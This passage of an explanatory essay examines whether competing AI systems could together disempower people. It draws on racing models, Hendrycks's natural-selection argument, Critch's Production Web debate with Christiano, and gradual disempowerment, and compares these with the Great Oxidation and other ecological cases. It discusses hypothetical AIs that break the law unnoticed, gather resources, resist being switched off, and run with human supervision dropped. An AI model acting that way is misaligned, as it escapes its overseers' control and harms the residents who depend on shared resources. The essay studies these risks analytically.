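The latest estimate from Cambridge is higher, at an annual rate of about 190 terawatt-hours in December 2025, according to a talk by Alexander Neumueller reported in TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix*. The figure is preliminary and relies largely on a survey of companies with a little more than half of the network's computing power. The 93 large AI data centers discussed earlier would use less, about 149 terawatt-hours, even at full power all year.

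Since then the prize has shrunk. Figures from the investment firm CoinShares, reported in Asianet Newsable's *Bitcoin Mining Faces A Shakeout*, imply that miners' revenue was running at about $9 billion a year in June 2026. In the second quarter, listed mining companies spent an average of $75,500 in cash per bitcoin, while a bitcoin was worth $58,400 at the quarter's end. Spending can exceed the prize for a while because miners can't undo their commitments at once. The mining company Core Scientific, for example, kept its remaining machines running only to offset the cost of power it had already contracted for.

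Several companies are now leaving cryptocurrency mining. CoinShares estimates that AI work earns about $1.5 million a year in profit per megawatt, compared with $0.5 million for mining, so some of the electricity they used for mining will go to AI.

In September 2022, Ethereum, another cryptocurrency network, left the race by changing its rules to choose winners by how many coins they deposit instead of by computing power. Participants who follow the rules get their deposits back, whereas miners never recover the electricity they use. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New report maps Ethereum's climate footprint with new precision* (2026) puts the network's consumption at 7.87 gigawatt-hours a year, more than 99.9% below its level before the switch. The expense of mining makes a network's records hard to falsify, but Ethereum now protects its records with far less electricity. No single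 miner could have achieved this saving by switching off its own machines.

### When the effort is risk

Companies that build AI can compete by taking risks as well as by spending money. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

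A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Suppose nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth *se* more than letting a rival win. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* is µ/(*en*), so with two teams, µ = 1 and *e* = 1, each chooses a safety level of one half. Here µ = 1 means that dropping all precautions gains a team as much as the whole gap between the weakest and the strongest possible team. The formulas in the paper then give these probabilities of disaster:

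| Enmity (*e*) | Capabilities that each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | Its own | 67% | 83% |
| 1 | Everyone's | 67% | 83% |
| 0.5 | None | 0% | 60% |
| 0.5 | Its own | 56% | 72% |
| 0.5 | Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams make a disaster more likely in every row, and less enmity makes it less likely. Disaster is least likely when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because teams can use that knowledge to decide when to gamble. If every team knows where the others stand, the leader needs only enough speed to stay ahead of the second-placed team, so its safety depends on the size of its lead, which is usually small when five teams compete. But at an enmity of 0.5, teams that know their own capability run less risk if they also know everyone else's, because a leader that can see it is well ahead doesn't need to gamble.

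Extra teams can make the race safer if capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

The numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real µ or *e*. The model also has a single winner and a single moment of danger. In Beren's picture, a developer who arrives a few months late loses little besides market share. That corresponds to a low *e*, which gives developers much less reason to neglect safety. Much of the dispute about racing is over whether coming first brings a lasting advantage.

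### Spending and pacing in 2026

In the current AI race, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (2026). If all four double their computing power, the total doubles and their ranking stays the same, as in mining. But a data center, unlike a mining machine, can serve customers even if its owner's ranking doesn't improve.

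Some AI developers want to slow the race. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Coordination on pace would work like the cap on lobbying. It could leave every developer's chances about the same at lower cost and risk, but each would gain by exceeding the limit while the others kept to it. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest agreements as a way out of the race. Evaluators could check that companies keep such an agreement. If they also revealed how close each rival is, that information could raise or lower the risk in their model, depending partly on how hostile the teams are.

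By October 7, 2026, no binding agreement to limit the pace of AI development had followed. On September 29, six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes it as voluntary and unenforceable in court. The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on advanced AI, but not to limit their developers.

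### What competition produces

Not all the money in a race is wasted. Suppose a hospital would pay up to 100 for an AI service that costs 20 to supply. A single supplier might charge 95. Two suppliers who compete on price might charge 30, which leaves the hospital 70 better off instead of 5. Price competition also cuts the profit from 75 to 10, so the suppliers have less reason to spend money fighting over it. The hospital loses this benefit if the suppliers are racing to become the only one left.

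Stock trading shows both effects. Aquilina and colleagues write that the shift from human traders to electronic markets clearly reduced the cost of trading. But most of that reduction seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, when competition replaced people on trading floors with computers. The later race to cut trading times from thousandths of a second to millionths offers ordinary investors much less.

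The contestants in all these cases are companies run for profit. They need customers, and their owners give up when the prize shrinks, as the bitcoin miners are doing. A misaligned agent A would have no investors and wouldn't care whether anyone bought product A. It would keep fighting for the contract as long as it expected the fight to yield more of the product than its resources could produce elsewhere.

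The stakes may also be higher for such AIs. An AI that expects its rival to destroy it has little reason to save anything, whereas a company that loses a contract keeps whatever it didn't spend. Suppose A has 30 units of resources and B has 20, and they compete for a prize worth 100 in a contest where the loser loses everything. Unless fear of attack keeps them from fighting, each does best by spending all it has, and A wins three times in five. Each AI therefore has a reason to gather more resources than its rival long before the contest begins.

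## How competition selects for AIs that gather resources

Most of the town's AIs may gather no more money or electricity than their tasks require. But if a few gather more, and use it to run extra copies of themselves or win more customers, those few can eventually make up most of the AIs in town without any AI changing its goal.

Suppose two groups of AIs start with equal resources. The fast growers reinvest everything they earn and grow by 10% a period. The careful AIs spend part of their earnings on clean water for local residents, wait for council approval before building, and grow by 5%. After 50 periods, the fast growers have 117 times what they started with and the careful AIs have 11.5 times, so the fast growers hold 91% of the total. If the fast growers had started with only 1% of the total, they would hold 9% after 50 periods and just over half after 100.

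The careful AIs end up richer than they began, and they end up with less only of things whose supply is fixed. For example, if the two groups divided 100 fields in proportion to their resources, the careful AIs' share would fall from 50 fields to 9.

The careful AIs end up with a small share of resources only if being careful puts them at a large and lasting disadvantage. If they grew by 9.9% instead of 5%, they would still hold 49% of the total after 50 periods. If they lost half their resources once and then grew as fast as the others, they would keep a third of the total indefinitely.

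### Natural selection without genes

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) applies the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection to AIs. The conditions, which do not require genes, are that individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others.

AIs differ because companies adapt them to different jobs and give them different limits. One company might tell its AI never to break the law, while another tells its AI not to get caught. Later AIs resemble earlier ones whenever a developer copies a model, retrains it, reuses its training data or imitates a competitor. Hendrycks gives the example of Microsoft replacing Internet Explorer with Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome.

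Some AIs will also spread faster than others. An AI told not to get caught breaking the law can do everything a law-abiding one can, and it does better whenever it can break the law unnoticed, so more companies will copy it. An AI that has become part of a company's daily operations will probably outlast one that staff can easily switch off.

Hendrycks calls such traits selfish, whether or not the AI intends any harm. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, even counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build smarter successors that are harder to understand, because this reduces human control. Hendrycks concludes that it isn't enough for some developers to build safe AIs, since AIs from less scrupulous developers will outcompete the safe ones.

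His historical evidence is that developers have repeatedly given up transparency for performance. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, a later, stronger program, learned by playing against itself, and its decisions are much harder to explain. This shows that people will accept systems they don't fully understand, but not that they prefer disobedient ones, which would be worse products for most jobs.

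### Wolves or dogs?

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, doubt that AI development is much like natural selection. They argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct it more, and they compare AI development to domestication. Just as dog breeders kept the animals that suited them, AI developers can keep the AIs that do as people ask, so even a ruthless market might reward obedience.

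Maarten Boudry still takes the danger of natural selection seriously. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he calls it a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, in software as well as in nature. He considers it a better reason to worry than instrumental convergence, which he thinks rests on contested assumptions. Human Progress, summarizing his position, warns against creating AIs that evolve in uncontrolled, competitive environments. Boudry and Hendrycks therefore largely agree about what natural selection would produce, but disagree about whether people will keep control of the selection.

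People do most of the selecting now, which supports Boudry's view. But breeders can select only for traits they notice. Hendrycks points out that an AI that only appears useful can sell as well as one that is, and that training on human approval can teach a model to say what people expect to hear. Companies also select for profit, so agent A's owners might keep it because it is good at getting power plants built despite residents' opposition. And if companies let AIs choose suppliers and design their own successors, AIs will increasingly decide which AIs spread.

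Selection can also favor cooperation. In some of the small groups that Willis and colleagues simulated, public-spirited users earned enough that others copied them.

### The Production Web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which Critch published in March 2021, tells stories about how competition among companies could end in human extinction. The main story begins with software that helps managers. Companies discover that it can do most of a manager's job, and those that don't automate fall behind. The automated companies make deals with one another faster than people can. Eventually a network of them, which Critch calls the Production Web, spans materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing and can run without any outside company. Each company in it aims, roughly, to maximize production in its industry.

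For a long time, people are pleased. Goods are cheap and laid-off workers get generous retirement packages. It is hard to bring a legal case against the companies, because competition law is based on whether consumers benefit, and they do. By the time people realize that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and supply everyone's basic needs. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

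Critch retells the story with the steps in a different order or done by different parties, and it ends the same way each time. In one version, companies automate engineering before management. In another, banks automate to keep up, and countries with strict rules either loosen them or lose ground to countries without them. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it continues when disturbed and doesn't depend on who does what. For example, if one person wanders off while a group is walking to a restaurant, the rest keep going and that person catches up, and the group arrives no matter who walks in front.

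Critch thinks competitive pressure acts as a control loop that keeps the process on course, as a thermostat keeps a room at one temperature. A company that slows down to consult people loses business until it speeds up or closes, so correcting a single company's AI changes little. Critch wants developers to build AIs that care about human survival, and he also wants to reduce the pressure itself by finding more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another.

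### Would a loyal company fall behind?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disagreed in the comments on the post. He argued that a company whose AI truly served its shareholders would automate as fully, trade as quickly and invest as much as any other, and would differ only in what it did with the proceeds. Its AI would warn the board long before food or oxygen ran short, and if they did run short, it would work as hard to secure them as other AIs worked to build factories. Christiano concluded that the shareholders in Critch's story lose because their AIs are misaligned, and that competition alone can't explain their loss.

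Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. In his scenario, a company's AI at first meets regularly with the board, which corrects its course. The board then notices that the meetings slow the company down and tells the AI to carry on without them. The AI might warn that it will serve the board less well, but it complies. Every board wishes the others would keep meeting with their AIs, but the boards fail to reach an agreement, and antitrust law makes agreement harder.

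Christiano replied that an AI that satisfies its owners one decision at a time while drifting away from what they want is a central example of misalignment. He also doubted that serving people costs enough to matter. He imagined an owner who saves 95% of income while the average is 99%, and estimated that the owner's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the loss is only about a third. Taxes and wars redistribute wealth much faster.

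Another commenter added that the United States and China would act if loyal AI advisers told their leaders that they were about to die. A handful of governments could force a slowdown, and they could reach a bargain much more easily than thousands of companies could. Critch was less confident. He gave at least a 10% chance to a race between cultures that ends in human extinction, and at most about 3% to a takeover by a single power.

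Christiano's argument is stronger than Critch's for companies that stay loyal to their owners. Critch gives a reason owners might give up that loyalty gradually, and the reason is stronger the more supervision slows a company down. If supervision cuts a company's growth from 10% to 5%, its unsupervised rivals end up with 91% of the total in the earlier example. If supervision cuts growth only to 9.9%, they end up with 51%. Neither Christiano nor Critch measured how much supervision slows growth.

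Christiano's reply also applies only to people whose AIs work for them. Residents who own no shares in either firm would still have to rely on taxes, laws or generosity. Nor does it apply to agents A and B, which never shared their owners' goals.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Residents without shares can still bargain, because firms need their labor and the town needs their taxes. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because these systems can't run without people. For over a century, about 60% of US GDP has gone to workers, who spend much of that money on what other people produce. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and the soldiers and officials can refuse orders. A harmful ideology usually disappears if it ruins the communities that believe in it.

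AI could take over all of these roles. Workers would then lose the wages they spend, governments would live on taxes from AI companies, and automated police wouldn't refuse orders. The nearest existing case is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its citizens. Such governments depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. But they still need human soldiers, so the comparison shows only part of what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

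Some remedies would move the problem elsewhere. If the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could still buy food. But they would depend on the government for money, and the government would no longer need their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people grow richer while their share of economic influence shrinks, like the careful AIs that grew eleven-fold but ended up with a 9% share. In absolute disempowerment, AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities. Either could happen without AIs conspiring or seeking power, even if every AI did what its user asked.

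*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. The assumption matters because a gradual process gives people time to interrupt it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, and that people who resisted would lose their positions to people who didn't. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. But they don't show that people will act too late. For example, people could secure shares in AI companies through their votes while governments still need voters' taxes.

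### Can good values compete?

In a July 2025 talk called "Can goodness compete?", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished labor from the values that direct it. When parents hire a security guard to protect their children, the guard supplies the labor and the parents supply the values. Carlsmith thinks that human labor will eventually be unable to compete with AI labor, but that human values could still compete if AIs work on their behalf, as in Christiano's loyal company.

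Some values might lose anyway. Carlsmith's main worry is an AI with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose that burning up a whole galaxy lets an AI reach the next one slightly sooner. An AI that wants paperclips would agree with its rivals not to do this, since it wants the matter for paperclips. Agreements can end a race that all the competitors regret, but a locust-like AI wouldn't agree to stop, because it wants to burn resources and move on.

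Agent A would be vulnerable too. Every ton of steel it turns into product A is a ton it doesn't use for power plants, so an AI that built only power plants would outgrow it. Agent A could copy its rival by building only plants for now and making its product later, which theorists call strategy stealing. But if the rival never stops growing, agent A may never be able to start production without falling behind. Selection therefore threatens the final goals of misaligned AIs as well as those of people.

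Carlsmith lists other possible handicaps, such as refusing to lie or steal, having fragile human bodies to protect, and stopping to reflect. Over time, AIs could also come to want resources for their own sake, because those that do may have an advantage over those that want them only as a means.

How much this matters depends partly on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. One commenter on the talk thought there was perhaps an 80% chance that defenders would have the advantage in space, and estimated that ignoring locusts would therefore reduce the future's value by about 20%. Carlsmith is less sure about the physics. He also doubts that a locust world would necessarily be worthless, since locusts would need to be intelligent and might be conscious.

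### Exact copies and settled orders

Selection needs new variants, and AIs may be able to prevent them. Parents can't ensure that their children share their values, but an AI could copy its goal exactly and check the copies. If every AI did so, selection could act only on the goals that existed at the start.

A single error could introduce a faster-growing variant. Suppose one careful AI in a million loses its concern for the residents and starts growing by 10% a period instead of 5%. Its descendants would need about 300 periods to reach half the total, and for the first 190 they would hold less than 1%. Anyone looking for them would therefore have a long time to find them. Customers who retrain AIs for their own purposes would produce variants much more often than errors would.

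Traits can also pass between AIs that aren't copies of each other. Kulveit and colleagues describe "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. News stories and social media posts about it entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behavior in another company's model, Llama 3.1. Developers now usually adjust their models to prevent this, so people selected against the trait once they noticed it.

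People or AIs could also end the competition. Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented global coordination could thwart natural selection. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require a lot of coordination, at least to keep locust-like AIs from becoming powerful. But he worries that a government strong enough to stop every dangerous newcomer could also stop learning, experiment and dissent.

AIs could agree not to fight each other and still endanger people. In a faster version of the Production Web scenario, three organizations run by software are covering the Earth with factories. To avoid a fight, they divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors. Each then expands as fast as it can within its own sector so that it will be well defended if war comes later, and people still run out of farmland, water and air.

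## Competing species that changed the biosphere together

Organisms have changed the whole planet's air without any agreement or division of territory. Until about 2.4 billion years ago, the air held almost no oxygen. Then bacteria competing for light and nutrients released enough oxygen to rust iron on land, a change geologists call the Great Oxidation.

The oxygen came from cyanobacteria, microbes that use sunlight to make organic matter out of carbon dioxide and water:

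CO₂ + H₂O → CH₂O + O₂

CH₂O stands for the organic matter, and the oxygen is waste. When the cell dies and rots, the reaction runs backwards and takes up the oxygen. According to a calculation in *The Archean atmosphere*, a review of evidence about the early air, decay today undoes the reaction in about 50 years. Oxygen can build up for longer only if some dead matter sinks into mud and stays there.

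Even then, the oxygen didn't last. Volcanoes gave off gases that react with it, such as hydrogen and carbon monoxide, and seafloor vents gave off dissolved iron, which rusts. Volcanoes and vents kept adding to these oxygen sinks, so they didn't simply fill up. While the sinks took up oxygen faster than carbon burial freed it, oxygen collected only in small patches of water around the bacteria.

Researchers disagree about how long this delay lasted. *Mantle data imply a decline of oxidizable volcanic gases* cites signs of oxygen in shallow seas 3.2 to 3.0 billion years ago, which would make the delay more than half a billion years. *Dating the Bacterial Tree of Life Based on Ancient Symbiosis* puts the first oxygen-making cyanobacteria between 3.0 and 2.5 billion years ago, so the delay could have been much shorter.

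*An early origin of oxygenic photosynthesis delays the Great Oxidation* (Horne, Goldblatt and Kump, 2025) modeled the early Earth with different starting dates for oxygen-producing photosynthesis. The earlier it began, the longer oxygen took to build up in the atmosphere. In the model, oxygen and methane destroy each other until there is enough oxygen to form an ozone layer, which blocks the ultraviolet light that drives their destruction. Oxygen then lasts about a thousand times longer. A shortage of phosphorus, which all cells need, kept the bacteria from producing enough oxygen to reach that point.

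The air changed very little for a very long time. Once it passed the threshold, it changed in only about 10,000 years, according to *The Archean atmosphere*. The oxygen also destroyed much of the methane, a greenhouse gas, and the planet cooled by about 10°C.

### Rivals that made no oxygen

Cyanobacteria shared the oceans with other microbes that lived on sunlight but used dissolved iron in place of water and released no oxygen. *The Great Oxygenation Event as a consequence of ecological dynamics* (Olejarz, Iwasa and colleagues, 2021) models the competition between the two kinds for phosphate, a nutrient both needed. The iron-users outcompete cyanobacteria while iron is plentiful. As the supply of iron falls, they leave some phosphate unused, and cyanobacteria multiply on it. The oxygen that cyanobacteria release rusts the remaining iron, which leaves even less for the iron-users.

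The takeover can be hard to reverse. In one simulation, the iron-users lose control when the supply of iron falls below about 90 units, but they can't regain it until the supply rises above about 99. If other chemical reactions remove oxygen a quarter faster, the two kinds coexist for a while, and the change is gradual and reversible.

The rivals in the Great Oxidation therefore didn't all push oxygen levels in the same direction. The iron-users held oxygen down just by taking phosphate that cyanobacteria would have used. But every strain of cyanobacteria released oxygen, so which strain was ahead made little difference to the air.

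Oxygen also differs from the power plants that agents A and B compete for, because cyanobacteria had no use for most of it. They competed for phosphate and light, which served them as instrumental ends would serve an AI. The oxygen was more like the warm water that the two firms pump back into the lake.

### Who died

Popular accounts often call the Great Oxidation a mass extinction. *The strange history of atmospheric oxygen* ranks the deaths of microbes that couldn't tolerate oxygen among the worst biological disasters ever. *Theory and classification of mass extinction causation*, however, calls the evidence for a mass extinction among microbes scant because they left a poor fossil record. It still considers mass deaths a reasonable inference, since oxygen damages unprotected cells.

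*Microbial Diversity and Sulfur Cycling in an Early Earth Analogue* compared the oxygen-free part of a modern spring with nearby water exposed to air, and found far more kinds of microbe where there was no oxygen. The researchers suggest that the rise of oxygen cut back many ancient lineages. But the study compared habitats at only one spring, and other differences between them could also have affected diversity.

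Many microbes may have been ready for the Great Oxidation. *A diverse Palaeoproterozoic microbial ecosystem implies early eukaryogenesis* reports that most families of proteins that use or respond to oxygen evolved before it, perhaps in patches of water where oxygen collected early. *Granick revisited* describes how the older photosynthetic bacteria were displaced from the sunlit surface and survived deeper in the water or in layers of microbes, where they live on the light that cyanobacteria let through. One oxygen-avoiding way of life even seems to have evolved after the Great Oxidation, according to *Oxygenation of Earth's atmosphere induced metabolic and ecologic transformations*.

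So the older bacteria certainly lost most of the surface, and many kinds probably died out, but nobody can say how many.

### Trees competing for light

Land plants have competed by growing taller. Suppose two plants share 100 units of light. If both stay low, each catches 50. If one uses 20 units to grow a trunk while the other stays low, the taller plant catches 90 and has 70 left, while its neighbor gets 10. If both grow trunks, each catches 50 and has 30 left. Each plant does better with a trunk whatever the other does, so both grow one and end up with less than if both had stayed low.

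The first forests appeared about 385 million years ago. The light on a patch of forest is fixed, so the plants can't all increase their share. But their trunks store carbon from the air, and the roots that support those trunks break up rock. As the broken rock weathers, it takes carbon dioxide out of the air and releases nutrients that rivers carry to the sea.

Those nutrients may have contributed to a mass extinction about 372 million years ago. *Theory and classification of mass extinction causation* attributes the extinction to biological innovation. The nutrients would have increased growth in the sea, leading to more buried carbon, a cooler climate and water without enough oxygen for animals. The evidence is incomplete, and studies disagree about how much the weathering of rock on land changed at the time. If the explanation is right, competition between trees was part of the reason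 that sea animals outside that competition died.

### People, livestock and wild mammals

People compete too, as farmers, companies and countries, and together they have changed which mammals live on Earth. Lior Greenspoon, Ron Milo and colleagues estimated in 2023 that livestock weigh about 630 million tonnes, people about 390 million, wild marine mammals about 40 million and wild land mammals about 20 million. People and their livestock therefore make up about 94% of the total mass of mammals.

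The estimates for wild mammals are the least certain. Another team, led by Luca Santini, used measurements of local population density to estimate 55 million tonnes for 158 land species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) objected in *Reply to Santini et al* that about 85% of that mass belonged to only ten species and that the method gave implausibly large populations. But even if wild land mammals weighed five times as much as Greenspoon and colleagues estimated, people and livestock would still make up about nine-tenths of the mass of mammals on land.

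The total mass of large land mammals has grown as well. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* describes a widely cited comparison in which these mammals, counting people and livestock, held about 0.04 billion tonnes of carbon before a wave of extinctions that began tens of thousands of years ago, and hold about 0.17 billion now. It argues that the older figure may be much too low, so the increase may be smaller than fourfold. Total plant mass, by contrast, has fallen. *Biomass distribution of sympatric mammals in a European temperate forest* notes that people have replaced forest, which is dense in plant matter, with fields and pasture.

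Hunters killed many wild mammals directly, but farmers caused much of the loss by clearing land to grow food. A farmer who fenced off a field was usually competing with other farmers, not with deer. Competition between farmers also produced more food for people, as competition between AIs might produce more of products A and B.

A species' total weight doesn't measure its welfare, however. Cattle are among the most successful mammals on Earth by weight, but people decide when nearly all of them die.

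### When the total can grow and when it can't

In 1922 the mathematician Alfred Lotka argued that competition, through natural selection, tends to increase the total mass of living things, the speed at which matter circulates through them and the total flow of energy through them. He expected this as long as there is "an unutilized residue of matter and available energy".

*Maximum power in evolution, ecology and economics* explains that an organism that captures more energy than its competitors has an advantage because energy, as the ecologist Charles Hall puts it, is a general resource that can meet whatever need arises. This is close to Bostrom's reason for expecting AIs with different goals to want resources, but Lotka's argument does not require goals, because organisms that happen to capture more energy leave more descendants.

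Cyanobacteria fit the principle well. Iron was available only in some places, while water was almost everywhere, so photosynthesis that used water could spread to places where the older, iron-based kind could not. People fit it too. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* multiplied the weight of moving creatures by the distance they travel. Its estimate for wild animals could be off by a factor of three, but the finding in its title is a rough sign that matter now circulates faster.

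But the principle is a tendency that holds only under certain conditions. Lotka himself wrote that where energy is limited, the advantage goes to organisms that use it thriftily. A hibernating bear, for example, survives the winter by using less energy. *The Entropy of Entropy* describes a dispute, going back to Lotka, over whether nature moves toward a maximum of anything.

In 1973 the paleontologist Leigh Van Valen reported that, within a group of related organisms, old lineages were about as likely to die out as new ones. He explained this by assuming that living things share a fixed supply of energy and leave none of it unused. If one species captures more, the others together lose the same amount, until they adapt and the first species loses its advantage. He called this the Red Queen's hypothesis, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run as fast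 as she can to stay in the same place.

The fossil evidence for a constant risk of extinction has since weakened. Seth Finnegan and colleagues (2008) found in marine fossils that older groups of species were less likely to go extinct than younger ones. But Van Valen's point about a fixed supply is arithmetic and doesn't depend on the fossils.

In the town, Lotka's principle fits electricity, because the AIs can increase the total supply together, while the Red Queen fits land, because they can only compete for shares of a fixed amount. Sunlight delivers several thousand times as much energy to the Earth's surface as people use, so AIs could compete for a long time before running out of energy to collect.

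The trees are an intermediate case. Their competition for sunlight did not increase the supply, but it still changed the air. Similarly, AIs lobbying for the council's contract could use up steel and land whichever one won.

### Why the land is green

Competing species don't always strip the environment they share. In a well-known 1960 argument, the ecologists Nelson Hairston, Frederick Smith and Lawrence Slobodkin pointed out that most of the land is green. If food shortages limited the number of plant-eating animals, those animals would have eaten most of the plants. They haven't, and weather doesn't usually explain why, so the three ecologists concluded that predators keep plant-eaters scarce.

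They thought the predators were short of food and competed for it. This competition doesn't end the plants' protection, because a deer stops eating plants whichever wolf pack kills it. The packs' kills add up, and this time the combined effect is protective.

When the reservoir behind a dam in Venezuela filled in 1986, hilltops became islands, many of them too small for jaguars and other large predators. John Terborgh and colleagues reported in 2001 that rodents, howler monkeys, iguanas and leaf-cutter ants were 10 to 100 times as dense on these islands as on the mainland. The islands had far fewer seedlings and young trees. Ecologists call such an effect, which passes from predators through plant-eaters to plants, a trophic cascade.

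Adding a predator can also harm the plants. Off the Aleutian Islands of Alaska, sea otters eat the urchins that graze on kelp, a large seaweed. In 1998 James Estes and colleagues reported that killer whales had probably begun eating otters there. As the otters declined, the mass of urchins rose about eightfold and the kelp thinned to about a twelfth of its former density.

Researchers still dispute how far this explains why the land is green. Critics of the 1960 paper soon objected that much of the greenery is tough, poisonous or poor food. In 2002, Jonathan Shurin and colleagues compared 102 field experiments and found that predators affected plants most strongly on the bottoms of lakes and seas, and most weakly on land and among plankton. Predators can affect plants on land, as the Venezuelan islands show, but the land's greenness doesn't prove that they do everywhere.

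Bringing a predator back does not always undo the damage caused by its loss. Wolves returned to Yellowstone National Park in the 1990s after an absence of about 70 years. In a field experiment that ran there for about 20 years, N. Thompson Hobbs and colleagues (2024) found that willows along small streams recovered poorly, because beavers had left while the wolves were gone, and without beaver dams the water table had dropped below the willows' reach.

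Wolves protect grass because they eat deer and not grass. A second species of deer may reduce the numbers of the first, but it doesn't protect the grass. Agents A and B are more like two species of deer, because both use land, water and electricity that the town's residents need. Residents would need an AI that gains from restraining other AIs and takes little of what residents depend on. Brin tried to arrange this by rewarding AIs for exposing each other.

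### From species to AIs

Several writers have used biology to warn about AI. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay written with extensive help from AI, compares a superintelligence to cancer and to invasive species such as the brown tree snakes of Guam. A tumor redirects the body's blood supply to itself and evades the immune system, all without planning. The essay treats these as biological versions of gathering resources and avoiding shutdown. *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat*, from CASSE, a group that campaigns against economic growth, uses the mammal figures to argue that superior intelligence let people push other species to the margins.

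Fewer writers mention the Great Oxidation. *Sustainability and the Astrobiological Perspective* (2013) treats it as a precedent for species with energy-intensive technology, but focuses on climate change. *The Great Oxygenation Event*, part of the online You On AI Field Guide, describes it as an upheaval that poisoned one kind of life and made room for another.

Cyanobacteria and trees changed a world they shared with other species, without any agreement or understanding of what they were doing. These cases show that rivals don't need to conspire for their efforts to add up against someone else. But a few famous cases can't tell us how often this happens, since the many rivalries that left the planet unchanged get little attention.

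Unlike species, AIs could also plan and negotiate, which sometimes protects third parties. Countries whose fleets had competed to kill whales voted in 1982 to halt commercial whaling, and several whale populations have grown since. The people who pressed for the halt cared about whales or wanted some left to hunt. Two misaligned AIs could predict just as well what their factories would do to the residents' water, but they would change their plans only if they needed or feared the residents.

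The air changed slowly enough for some microbes to evolve defenses, but people facing rapid changes wouldn't have that time. The human case is a closer match for AI because people plan, negotiate and can clear a forest within one animal's lifetime. But it is also a case of one species dominating all others, and it resembles rival AIs only because people are divided among themselves.

Oxygen was good for some forms of life. Cells that use it get much more energy from their food, and large animals could hardly exist without it. But animals appeared more than a billion years after the Great Oxidation, and the microbes that oxygen drove from the surface gained nothing from them, except the ones that now live in animal guts. A world remade by competing AIs might also benefit someone, but not necessarily those who lived in it before.

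Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, an opinion article, offers some hope based on those survivors. Bacteria persisted after plants and animals evolved, so people might also keep a place of their own, perhaps on Earth if machines moved out into the solar system. The older photosynthetic bacteria kept the deep water because cyanobacteria did poorly there. Wild mammals likewise survive mostly in places too cold, steep or dry to farm. People need flat land, fresh water and a steady supply of power, and agents A and B would want all three.

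## How rival AIs could restrain one another

Cyanobacteria couldn't foresee what their rivals would do, but AIs could, which is why Wenger expects the threat of attack to restrain them.

Whether the threat works on agent A depends on what A stands to win and lose. Suppose the whole valley is worth 100 to A, peace gives every AI an equal share, and an AI that attacks and fails loses everything because the survivors destroy it. With B as its only rival, A gets 50 from peace. If it has a 60% chance of beating B, attacking is worth 60 on average, so A attacks. With four rivals, peace is worth only 20 to A, but now it has to beat all four. If it has a 60% chance against each and the fights are independent, it wins them all 13% of the time. Attacking is then worth 13 on average, so A keeps the peace.

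The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reach a similar conclusion in *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper on whether one AI would come to dominate the rest. An attacker with many opponents has to divide its resources among them, and an AI with many potential attackers has more reason to put resources into defense. The penalty for failure also matters a great deal. If a failed attack left A with 45 instead of nothing, A would attack B at any chance of success above 9%.

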